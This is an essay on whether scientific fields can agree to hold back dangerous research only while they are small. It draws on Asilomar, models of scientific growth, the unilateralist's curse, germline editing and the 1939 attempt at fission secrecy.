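# Research restraint while a field is still small, and whether AI has missed its chance

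## The claim that restraint is possible only while a field is small

Research restraint is a decision by researchers, firms or states not to do, publish or release work that they are able to do. In the best-known case, a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere in July 1974 to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Molecular biologists held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety rules in February 1975. Some writers on dangerous technology have since concluded that the biologists could stop because there were so few of them, and that a field that has grown large cannot do the same. If they are right, restraint in any technology is possible only early in its development. By 2026, writers on artificial intelligence had applied this argument to their own field.

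In this argument, a capable group is a laboratory, firm or state programme with the equipment and skill to do the work that would be restrained. Someone who only reads or writes the field's papers does not count. The restraint window is the period in which enough capable groups could still agree to hold back and keep to that agreement.

The number of participants needed for restraint to work depends on the harm. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If it destroys civilisation, they only delay the destruction by about a month. An agreement to take precautions can therefore tolerate a few defectors when the harm is minor, but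 needs nearly everyone to comply when a single escape would be catastrophic.

How many people must cooperate also depends on what is held back. Forgoing an experiment keeps the result unknown only if every group able to run it refrains. Researchers and a journal can agree to withhold a publication, but the researchers still have the knowledge, and the agreement works only until another laboratory finds the same thing. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Existential Risks*, recalls researchers who had found it surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible, and who then came under pressure to redact details of their paper. A firm or a government can keep a finished product, such as a crop or a drug, off the market even when the science behind it is in textbooks.

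### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A young field has few capable groups.
2. A few groups can agree to hold back, because their members know one another and can see who is keeping to the agreement.
3. Fields grow exponentially, so the number of groups doubles over some roughly steady period.
4. Growth adds capable groups, lowers the skill needed to become one, and creates money that restraint would put at risk.
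5. So a field that has not agreed on restraint early cannot agree on it later.

The first four steps support the claim that restraint gets harder as a field grows, but not the fifth step, that it becomes impossible. The fifth step needs a further premise, that no agreement will hold beyond some number of groups or some amount of money. Neither Rees nor the biochemist Paul Berg, the two scientists whose statements people cite most often, has offered such a threshold.

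Biology offers good support for the fourth step. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, officials trying to control biological weapons once focused on equipment that relatively few countries had, such as fermenters and high-containment facilities. Gene synthesis machines and reagents are now widely available, and people modify organisms in universities, companies, government laboratories and sometimes amateur workspaces. The National Academies likewise say that access to potentially dangerous information has spread well beyond the traditional scientific community.

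The argument's first step is weaker than it looks. The recombinant DNA field was small in 1974, but new methods had just made the work far easier than anyone expected, so that, as Grace puts it, suddenly anyone who wanted to could produce risky organisms. Leading scientists became much more concerned because less skilled colleagues could now use the technique. If that pattern is general, the chance for restraint comes when a technique becomes easy enough to frighten people, rather than when the field begins, and it starts to disappear at about the same time. However, Berg told Grace that for the first five or even ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology. Far more groups were interested in the technique than could use it.

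As for the second step, the biologists did agree, largely through personal contact. Berg put his own experiment on hold after the scientist Robert Pollack complained to him about it and he had talked it over with colleagues. Everyone observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it. But the biologists were not unanimous, even in a small field. James Watson signed the letter that called for the pause and then turned firmly against it. He, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against the organisers' statement at the end of the conference.

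They also gave up fairly little. The moratorium covered three types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Grace concludes that these smaller successes are little evidence about whether the same scientists could have paused the whole field indefinitely, since a complete halt would have been a vast sacrifice. So Asilomar supports only the premise that a few groups can agree to a short, narrow pause, which is weaker than the premise the argument uses.

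### Who has made the claim, and how firmly

Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers have thought important at Asilomar. Grace gives field size one sentence, saying that Rees "suspects" the field's small size made voluntary consensus easier to achieve. The source is a 2003 passage in which Rees called such a consensus "far harder to achieve today" because the community was far larger and competition, heightened by commercial pressure, was more intense.

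Rees has repeated the point for years and has grown more pessimistic. In a 2006 *Guardian* article, excerpted in Physics Today's *Martin Rees encouraging scientific responsibility* (2006), he again said that a voluntary moratorium was harder to achieve and added that an effective consensus must be worldwide. In *Existential Risks*, he finds it "surely far less likely" that scientists could regulate themselves as they did in the 1970s, partly because research has spread internationally. In Times Higher Education's *Watching the doomsday clock together*, he worries that nobody could enforce rules on gene editing worldwide. He told the Academy of Achievement that global enforcement would be as hopeless as it is for drug laws or tax laws.

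He uses his strongest word, "hopeless", for enforcing rules worldwide. He says only that an agreement among scientists would be harder or less likely. He was not at Asilomar as a biologist, and he gives no count of laboratories then or now. He also names size, nationality and money together, and since all three were favourable in the single episode, it cannot show which of them mattered.

Berg chaired the committee that called for the moratorium and helped to organise the conference. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he recalls that the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, offered a plausible plan, and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He doubts that the same approach would succeed on newer disputes such as stem cells, because they involve economic self-interest and irreconcilable ethical views. His explanation does not depend on the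 number of laboratories. In a 2008 essay that Grace quotes, he urged scientists from publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate research, "it will simply be too late". This is about as firm a statement of the claim as any participant has made, but it concerns who does the research rather than how many people do it.

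His evidence comes from Congress, where legislators took an interest in prohibiting recombinant DNA research after the conference. Berg believes that the founding of Genentech, an early biotechnology company, and its first share issue ended that interest. On his account, commercial stakes made a ban politically impossible, but they seem to have made the safety rules easier to keep. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but according to Grace, companies followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories did because they had more money for secure facilities and strong reasons not to alarm their neighbours.

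Commercial interest was also present throughout. The historian Doogab Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium and before the conference, and that Berg knew of the effort. But commercial interest did not yet dominate the field, which was the condition Berg set.

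Other explanations for Asilomar's success have nothing to do with the field's age or size. Twenty-five years later, one of the few non-scientists who had attended brought many of the original leaders back together with historians, ethicists and officials. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus at that reunion that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately narrowed the questions, keeping biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace much the same. Baltimore also said that the National Institutes of Health supplied more than 90% of the research money, so one agency could enforce the later guidelines almost everywhere. A large field with a single funder might therefore be easier to restrain than a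 small field with many.

A field's size is hard to separate from its agenda, because more people bring more questions. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an account of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, describes attendees whose interests were too varied for a single focused discussion like the one in 1975. This may support Rees, but it may equally mean that a large field could still agree if someone narrowed the question enough.

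### Three versions of the claim

People who say that restraint has to come early may mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

The strict version of the claim is that restraint is possible only early. It would be refuted by a single field that had many capable groups and a lot of money at stake, agreed to restraint late, and kept to the agreement. Failed late attempts do not prove the claim, because we would also expect many failures if late restraint were merely difficult. A possible counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, the work of individual scientists, with the convention, a treaty between states. Microbiology was no longer a young field by then. But the capable groups were weapons programmes,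 which may have been few, and the Los Angeles Review of Books calls the treaty "largely toothless".

Berg notes that some countries prohibit genetically modified plants in their food supply but accept drugs made with the same techniques. Those governments held back a product long after the science had spread widely. Their laws stop at their borders, so they can keep a product out of local shops but can't prevent a laboratory abroad from causing a global disaster. The strict version of the claim is therefore most plausible for experiments whose harm would cross borders, and least plausible for products that a state can inspect and refuse.

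A milder version holds that restraint is merely less burdensome early. This needs testing because late negotiators have some advantages. They may have evidence of actual harm, agencies with inspectors, and firms with property to lose. The companies that followed the recombinant DNA guidelines better than the universities did are a small piece of evidence for these advantages. Stronger evidence against the milder version would be a field in which an early attempt at restraint failed and a later one succeeded with no greater total burden, counting both the work given up and the effort of policing the restraint.

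On the third version, each new subfield that is costly to enter opens its own window for restraint, however large the parent field is. A big science could then restrain itself repeatedly, each time in its newest and most expensive subfield. Rees has made a similar point about timing, though not about cost. He told the NZ Herald that Britain handled stem cells better than genetically modified crops because scientists engaged with parliamentarians before commercial interests became involved. Berg, however, chose stem cells as his example of a dispute that no Asilomar could settle. They may both be right, since the British result came through politics, and Berg accepted that compromise in such disputes might be possible only by political means.

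Human germline editing, the alteration of genes that pass to later generations, is another new subfield in which scientists have asked for restraint. *Trust in Science* points out that some of those who called for a voluntary ban had led the call in the 1970s, and they presented Asilomar as the precedent. Germline editing is a poor test of the third version because the research community that could take up the new editing tools was already large and global. That version requires a subfield to be expensive to enter, not just new. It would be weakened if the few groups in an expensive subfield still failed to agree, or if newcomers from the parent field, bringing trained staff and tools, caught up before negotiations ended.

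### Whether restraint would be wise

Whether restraint is feasible is a separate question from whether it is a good idea. Rees himself calls the 1970s pause "perhaps over-cautious". According to Berg, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 2004 with no documented hazard to public health. In its summary of Grace's study, MIRI describes the feared dangers as effectively nonexistent and adds that experts disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this.

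Some critics object to restraint on principle. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Censoring science* (2006) announced a rebuttal of Rees's *Guardian* article by a computer security researcher, whose colleagues had long faced government attempts to restrict what they did and published. He cited John Wilkins, who wrote in the first English book on cryptology (1641) that if people had to conceal every useful invention that could be abused, nobody could lawfully practise any art or science. This objection does not affect the argument about field size, because a field small enough to restrain itself may still have good reason not to.

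Agreement may be easiest early on, when people know least about the harm. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recommend starting with strict guidelines and relaxing them as knowledge accumulates, as the biologists did. Twenty years after Asilomar, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools had some of them in the curriculum. This approach works well when new evidence keeps showing less risk than people feared. If the evidence had shown more risk, the biologists would have had to tighten the rules on a far larger field than the one that first agreed to them.

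## How growth in the number of groups limits the time for agreement

How much a delay sets back the people negotiating an agreement depends on how fast their field is growing. Growth is usually measured by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Derek de Solla Price, a historian who helped found the quantitative study of science, proposed the best-known figures. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, he called it a "fundamental law" that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the law had held since the early eighteenth century.

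Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, explained the steady doubling by the way papers give rise to other papers. On his figures, an average paper is cited about once a year and a new paper cites about 12 others, so every hundred existing papers lead to about eight new ones each year. The literature therefore grows exponentially, by roughly the same percentage every year.

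The number of scientists cannot grow exponentially forever. A reviewer of Price's 1963 book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that, at that rate, the country would have two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century. In their foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield say that Price cared less about exponential growth than about its S-shaped, or logistic, form. In logistic growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals at first and then levels off as it nears a ceiling. Price estimated in 1965 that the levelling off takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling is. He thought that it had begun in the most developed countries around 1950, but that developing countries would keep the world total doubling.

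The world total of scientific publications did keep doubling. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined publication counts from four databases and found a doubling time of 17.3 years over the whole history of modern science and 14.0 years since 1952. A single exponential curve fitted the counts for all publications better than a logistic curve, and a series of exponential curves with different rates for different periods fitted better still.

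A single field can stop growing exponentially. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, counted mathematical papers on determinants and matrices. Their total doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. Price thought that an expanding subject attracts new workers in proportion to its activity until the research front moves on, leaving a constant number of workers behind. A field with a constant number of workers would no longer outgrow an agreement among its members.

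### How new fields recruit

Most proposals for early restraint concern fields only a few years old, and these can behave quite differently from science as a whole. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated a new idea as something that spreads by contact, like an infection. They adapted an epidemic model that sorts researchers into four classes. Susceptible researchers (S) might take up the idea, exposed ones (E) have met it and are still learning, infected ones (I) publish on it and can teach others, and recovered ones (R) have stopped publishing on it. With N as the total, the numbers change as follows:

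- dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N
- dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Λ is the rate at which new researchers arrive, and β measures how effectively contact with an adopter passes on the idea. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, ρ is the effect of further contacts during it, and a researcher stays active on the topic for 1/γ years. In a population new to the idea, each adopter passes it to β/γ others on average.

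Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields:

| Field | Growth in authors | Contact rate (β) | Apprenticeship, years | Others reached per adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | Roughly linear for over 20 years | 13.4 | 5.0 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | S-shaped | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | S-shaped | 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | Fast, with no sign of levelling off | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
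| Carbon nanotubes | Fast, with levelling off predicted | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | Very slow for over 20 years, then roughly exponential | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, had the highest contact rates, and the most experimental ones, prions and nanotubes, had the lowest. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the difference between learning a pencil-and-paper technique and building a working laboratory. If they are right, capability spreads more slowly where it requires equipment, and researchers in an experimental field have more time to reach an agreement.

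The model fit all six curves closely, but it has five rates and four starting numbers to adjust, which makes it flexible enough to fit many smooth curves. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that contact drives growth. For inflation, Bettencourt and colleagues found that the contact rate made little difference to the result. Their recruitment figures for the two technological fields are also unreliable, since the text gives 40–50% a year for both while the table gives 4% for nanotubes and 103% for quantum computing.

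The equations are still useful for a field's first years. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review of such models, recommends them above all for the stage of expansion. Near the start, almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of adopters grows exponentially at a rate r that satisfies (r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ. Bettencourt and colleagues do not report these rates, but their fitted values imply an early doubling time of about 1.6 years for carbon nanotubes and 1.9 years for H5N1 influenza. A new field can apparently double about eight times as fast as science overall.

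Estimating the time available for agreement from the year of a field's first paper can be misleading. In quantum computing, the number of authors hardly grew for two decades, and then new algorithms and experiments in the mid-1990s brought in many kinds of expert at once. Anyone who measured the doubling time in 1985 would have badly overestimated how long the field would stay small enough for restraint.

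### The length of the window

Let N₀ be the number of capable groups today and T their doubling time, so that after t years there are N₀ × 2^(t/T) groups. If an agreement can hold among at most N* groups, the restraint window closes after

T × log₂(N*/N₀) years.

Neither Rees nor Berg supplied a limit on the number of groups, which is the hard part. One way to get it is to assume that a single breach defeats the agreement, and that each group breaches it with the same probability p, independently of the others. All n groups then comply with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that probability is 90% for ten groups, 37% for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand. If the negotiators want at least an even chance that everyone complies, the limit is about 69 groups. For other small values of p, it is about 0.69/p.

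Starting from ten groups, this gives the following windows, which are only illustrative because the values of p are chosen rather than measured.

| Chance that any one group breaks ranks | Full compliance less likely than not at | Window if groups double every 2 years | Window if groups double every 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 groups | Already closed | Already closed |
| 1% | 69 groups | 5.6 years | 39 years |
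| 0.1% | 693 groups | 12.2 years | 86 years |

An even chance is a poor standard when one breach could endanger everyone. If the negotiators require 90%, then with p at 1% the limit is about ten groups, and the time for agreement runs out within two months.

Halving p or the initial number of groups lengthens the window by only one doubling time, but the window doubles if the number of groups takes twice as long to double. In the example with p at 1%, halving p adds two years, while slowing growth so that the number of groups doubles every four years instead of every two adds 5.6 years. People who want more time might therefore do better to slow diffusion (the spread of a capability through publication, cheaper tools, trained people or copied products) than to collect firmer promises from existing groups.

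The calculation so far assumes that each group has only one chance to break the agreement, but a long agreement gives it many. Suppose instead that each group has a 1% chance of breaking it every year. If there are ten groups at the start and the number doubles every two years, the probability that all of them have complied falls below one half after about 3.5 years. If the number stayed at ten, this would take about seven years. A pause of a few months, like the one before Asilomar, is much easier to keep. With ten groups and the same yearly risk, the probability that all of them would comply for seven months is about 94%.

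Exponential growth is also a pessimistic assumption, since many fields level off. Suppose the number of capable groups follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, it reaches the limit of 69 after about 8.6 years instead of 5.6. With a ceiling of 60, it never reaches the limit, and the time for agreement does not run out. Whether restraint becomes impossible, as the original argument concludes, or only gets harder therefore depends on whether the ceiling is above the limit. The ceiling may be very high in a field where anyone with a computer can do the work, and may be low where each group needs a rare and costly machine.

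The window for agreement may not open as soon as a field begins. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) mapped coauthorship in eight fields and found that the fields began as small, disconnected networks. Researchers who don't know of one another cannot make an agreement, however few they are. Later, the field becomes too large for personal contact to connect everyone. Price used the old term "invisible college" for an informal circle of scientists who work on the same problems, and in 1965 he estimated that a typical cluster had about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. An agreement like the biologists' may be easiest after such a circle has formed and before the field has outgrown it.

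### When one group can decide for all

A well-meaning and careful group may still go ahead with research that others hold back from. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can carry out a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. A harmful project goes ahead as soon as one of them wrongly judges it to be good. The actor who most underestimates the harm therefore decides for all, and the more actors there are, the larger that actor's error is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

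In this model, the true value of the project is V, and each actor sees V plus an error. For a harmful project, V is negative, and p is the probability that the error is large enough to make the project look good. The probability that at least one of n actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the compliance formula's probability that all of them hold back. If the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

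This gives p an interpretation that the window formula lacks. For well-meaning groups, p measures how debatable the harm is. It falls to 1% only if the true value is about 2.3 standard deviations below zero, and to 0.1% only at about 3.1. Sixty groups might well all hold back from a project that almost everyone can see is terrible, even if one of five groups would go ahead with a project that is only probably bad. Better evidence of harm could therefore lengthen the window, though the number of groups keeps growing while scientists gather it.

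Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the design, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of *Progressive* magazine, who believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors make themselves less likely to act alone. One of the three ways they describe is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, although this may itself release the dangerous information, and they may still disagree afterwards. Another is for each actor to correct its own estimate for the curse, just as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than an item seems worth, because the winner is usually someone who has overestimated it. In one version of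 the model, an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two actors, or more than one standard deviation when there are four.

The third way is to leave the decision to somebody else, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." The group might hold a vote, follow existing laws and customs, or let its tallest member decide. Even this last, arbitrary rule removes the bias, because only one person's error then counts. Actors who cannot communicate can each imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium, in which scientists gave up acting alone until they could decide together.

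A vote among the capable groups may leave out many of a project's opponents, which weakens it as a means of restraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. For the same reason, the groups in a dangerous field are probably more optimistic about it than the model's random errors imply, so p would be higher.

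If every party must sign before an agreement takes effect, any one of them can also block it, so the party with the lowest opinion of restraint decides for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the most serious objection to their own principle. Many advances that people now value came from dissenters whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures,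 and that people may have deferred too much to authority in the past for other reasons. Nobody can settle the dispute from the historical record without a count of cases. But a society can usually recover from a leaked document, and the case for deference is much stronger when it could not recover from the mistake.

### A norm that one scientist broke

Gene editing shows that an informal norm may do little to restrain someone determined to ignore it. In 2015 the first international summit on human gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* recounts. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had disabled a gene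 called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV.

*Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* describes the criticism of He Jiankui as almost universal, and Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, wrote that he had violated the ethical consensus of scientists all over the world. The criticism came after the twins had been born. He's case fits the unilateralist's curse only in part. He said that he wanted to protect the children from infection, but doctors already had other ways to do that, and he sat on the boards of several companies.

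The state could punish him, which the scientists could not. According to *Human genome editing*, a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two embryologists in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that leading scientists also called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. The breach ended the record of full compliance, but efforts to restrain others continued, and the response to it probably made it riskier for the next scientist to go ahead.

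### What the compliance formula leaves out

The window formula needs a count of capable groups, but historians of science mostly count papers and authors. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists which suggests that the literature has grown because there are more researchers, not because each of them publishes more. But the relation between authors and papers varies by field. Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of papers per year rises as a power of the number of new authors, with an exponent that ranges from 0.78 for prions to 1.37 for quantum computing. With ten times as many new authors, yearly papers would increase about sixfold for prions and 23-fold for quantum computing.

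The number of authors is also a poor measure of the number of laboratories. Price observed in 1965 that most people who publish one or two papers never publish again, and that about the square root of the total number of authors write half of the literature. If the number of capable groups grew like this productive core, its doubling time would be twice that of the number of authors, and the time for agreement would be twice as long as an estimate based on authors. Counting authors can also overestimate the time available, because secret programmes do not publish. Bornmann and colleagues found a slowdown in publications around the Second World War, and note that war research continued without appearing in the open literature. An agreement on dangerous work would most need to include weapons programmes.

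The formula also assumes that p is fixed for each group, but a dominant funder can lower it, as the National Institutes of Health probably did for recombinant DNA. The threat of prison may also lower it. If such measures cut p from 1% to 0.1%, the window in the example grows by 6.6 years. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that obeying national law only moves the curse from groups to countries, since the country most eager for the project is the most likely to permit it.

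For many kinds of restraint, it is far too strict to assume that one breach ruins everything. With 100 groups and p at 1%, the chance of full compliance is only 37%, but the chance of at most three breaches is 98%. If the harm depends on the share of groups that defect, growth in the field need not limit the time for agreement. An agreement that can tolerate one defector in twenty becomes safer with more groups, provided that p stays at 1% and the groups decide independently, because the share of defectors then settles closer to 1%. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning for decades, and no birth of a cloned child has been confirmed, although many laboratories can clone other mammals. These bans are a counterexample to the strong claim that a field with many capable groups cannot hold back.

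The least realistic assumption is that groups decide independently, because they read the same papers, apply to the same funders and watch one another. This dependence can make full compliance more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of 100 groups is tempted to break the agreement, and a 50% chance that each breaks it with probability 2%. The average risk per group is still 1%, but the probability that all of them comply is 57%, compared with 37% if they decided independently.

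Rivalry has the opposite effect. A group that expects a competitor to go ahead has a reason to go first, and a single known breach can release everyone else from their promises. p then rises with every new competitor, and the time for agreement runs out sooner than the formula predicts. p may also be high from the start in a small field whose members have strong reasons to distrust one another. With p at 1%, ten groups would have about a 90% chance of all complying, but the very few groups that studied nuclear fission in 1939 failed at first to agree on secrecy.

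## Nuclear fission, 1939–1940: a small field that first failed to hold back

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, which releases a large amount of energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found the first clear evidence of it in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, an element roughly half as heavy. Their colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Frisch confirmed this with a physics experiment in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939.

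Other laboratories repeated the experiment almost at once. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), the news slipped out to American physicists at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. A group at Columbia University saw the energetic fragments on 25 January, and groups at the Carnegie Institution of Washington and Johns Hopkins University saw them three days later. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper and observed it the next day.

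Nobody could have kept fission secret after that. But physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. If it released enough to split further nuclei, they would start a chain reaction, which could provide the energy for a power station or a bomb.

### Szilárd's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan. They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilárd then had in mind. They also suspected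 him of wanting money from his patents, and the idea of secrecy in science was alien to them. Szilárd predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

By January 1939 Szilárd was in New York, unemployed but in touch with the physicists at Columbia, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy. When Szilárd suggested keeping fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

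On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, believing that Joliot was working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if the New York physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

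The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When they learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the average number of neutrons per fission.

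On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a close friend of Halban's, cabled a definite plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The plan quickly gathered support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back it in Britain, the Carnegie group promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed to it although he doubted it could work.

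Joliot's group answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported on the Carnegie group's work. Szilárd pointed out that the Carnegie neutrons emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the paper appeared on 22 April. The Columbia physicists gave up and published too.

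Governments responded within days. In Germany, two physical chemists wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive on 24 April, and five days later a Reich Ministry of Education conference decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College raised the alarm, and by 26 April a minister was asking other departments to buy up Belgian uranium. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, concludes that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That probably overstates the effect on Britain, where the research was close to lapsing by the end of the year. It revived in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of U-235, the rare isotope of uranium that slow neutrons can split.

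### Many papers, few capable groups

Louis Turner (1940), a Princeton physicist, reviewed the field's first year in the January issue of *Reviews of Modern Physics*. His list of 133 references, reprinted in JF Ptak Science Books' *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (2013), has 29 entries from 1934 to 1938, nine of them from 1938, and 104 from 1939. The yearly number therefore rose more than elevenfold from 1938 to 1939, doubling about every three and a half months. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because Turner had reason to cite nearly everything from 1939 but only the older papers that had turned out to matter.

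Four journals published 97 of the 104 entries from 1939. The *Physical Review* had 39, *Nature* 26, the French *Comptes rendus* 18 and the German *Naturwissenschaften* 14. A handful of editors could have delayed almost the whole literature, but one of them worked in Nazi Germany. In June 1939 *Naturwissenschaften* printed an article by Siegfried Flügge, a Berlin physicist, who calculated that a chain reaction would use up all the available uranium in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in an exceedingly violent explosion. Szilárd's plan covered only laboratories outside the dictatorships, so it could not have stopped German physicists from thinking about a bomb.

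Far fewer groups could do the critical experiments than the number of papers suggests. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard about fission early but did not pursue it because they were busy with lighter elements. Detecting the neutrons required a powerful radioactive source, ingenuity and an interest in chain reactions. Weart finds that in early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it, though both believed scientists everywhere were hard at work on it. If each group had a 1% risk of a breach, the compliance formula would give two groups a 98% chance of both holding back. They failed to do so, which shows that small size was not sufficient for restraint.

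### Why so few groups could not agree

The French kept publishing partly because they would lose the credit if they held back and somebody else published. They feared that they would then have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power for industry. Weisskopf's plan protected the date of a discovery but not the rewards that came with publishing it. Szilárd later saw this problem and suggested a fund to pay extra salary to young physicists who gave up publication.

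The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent. As far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the pact more plausible to them.

They also had reason to think that the Americans were not withholding their results. On 16 March Science Service, an American news agency, wrongly described the French discovery as confirmation of something the Carnegie group had already announced. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, gives another version, in which Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In either version, a misunderstanding about who was complying helped to defeat the plan. The argument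 for early restraint depends on members of a small field being able to watch one another, but these few groups, communicating by letter and cable across an ocean, could not.

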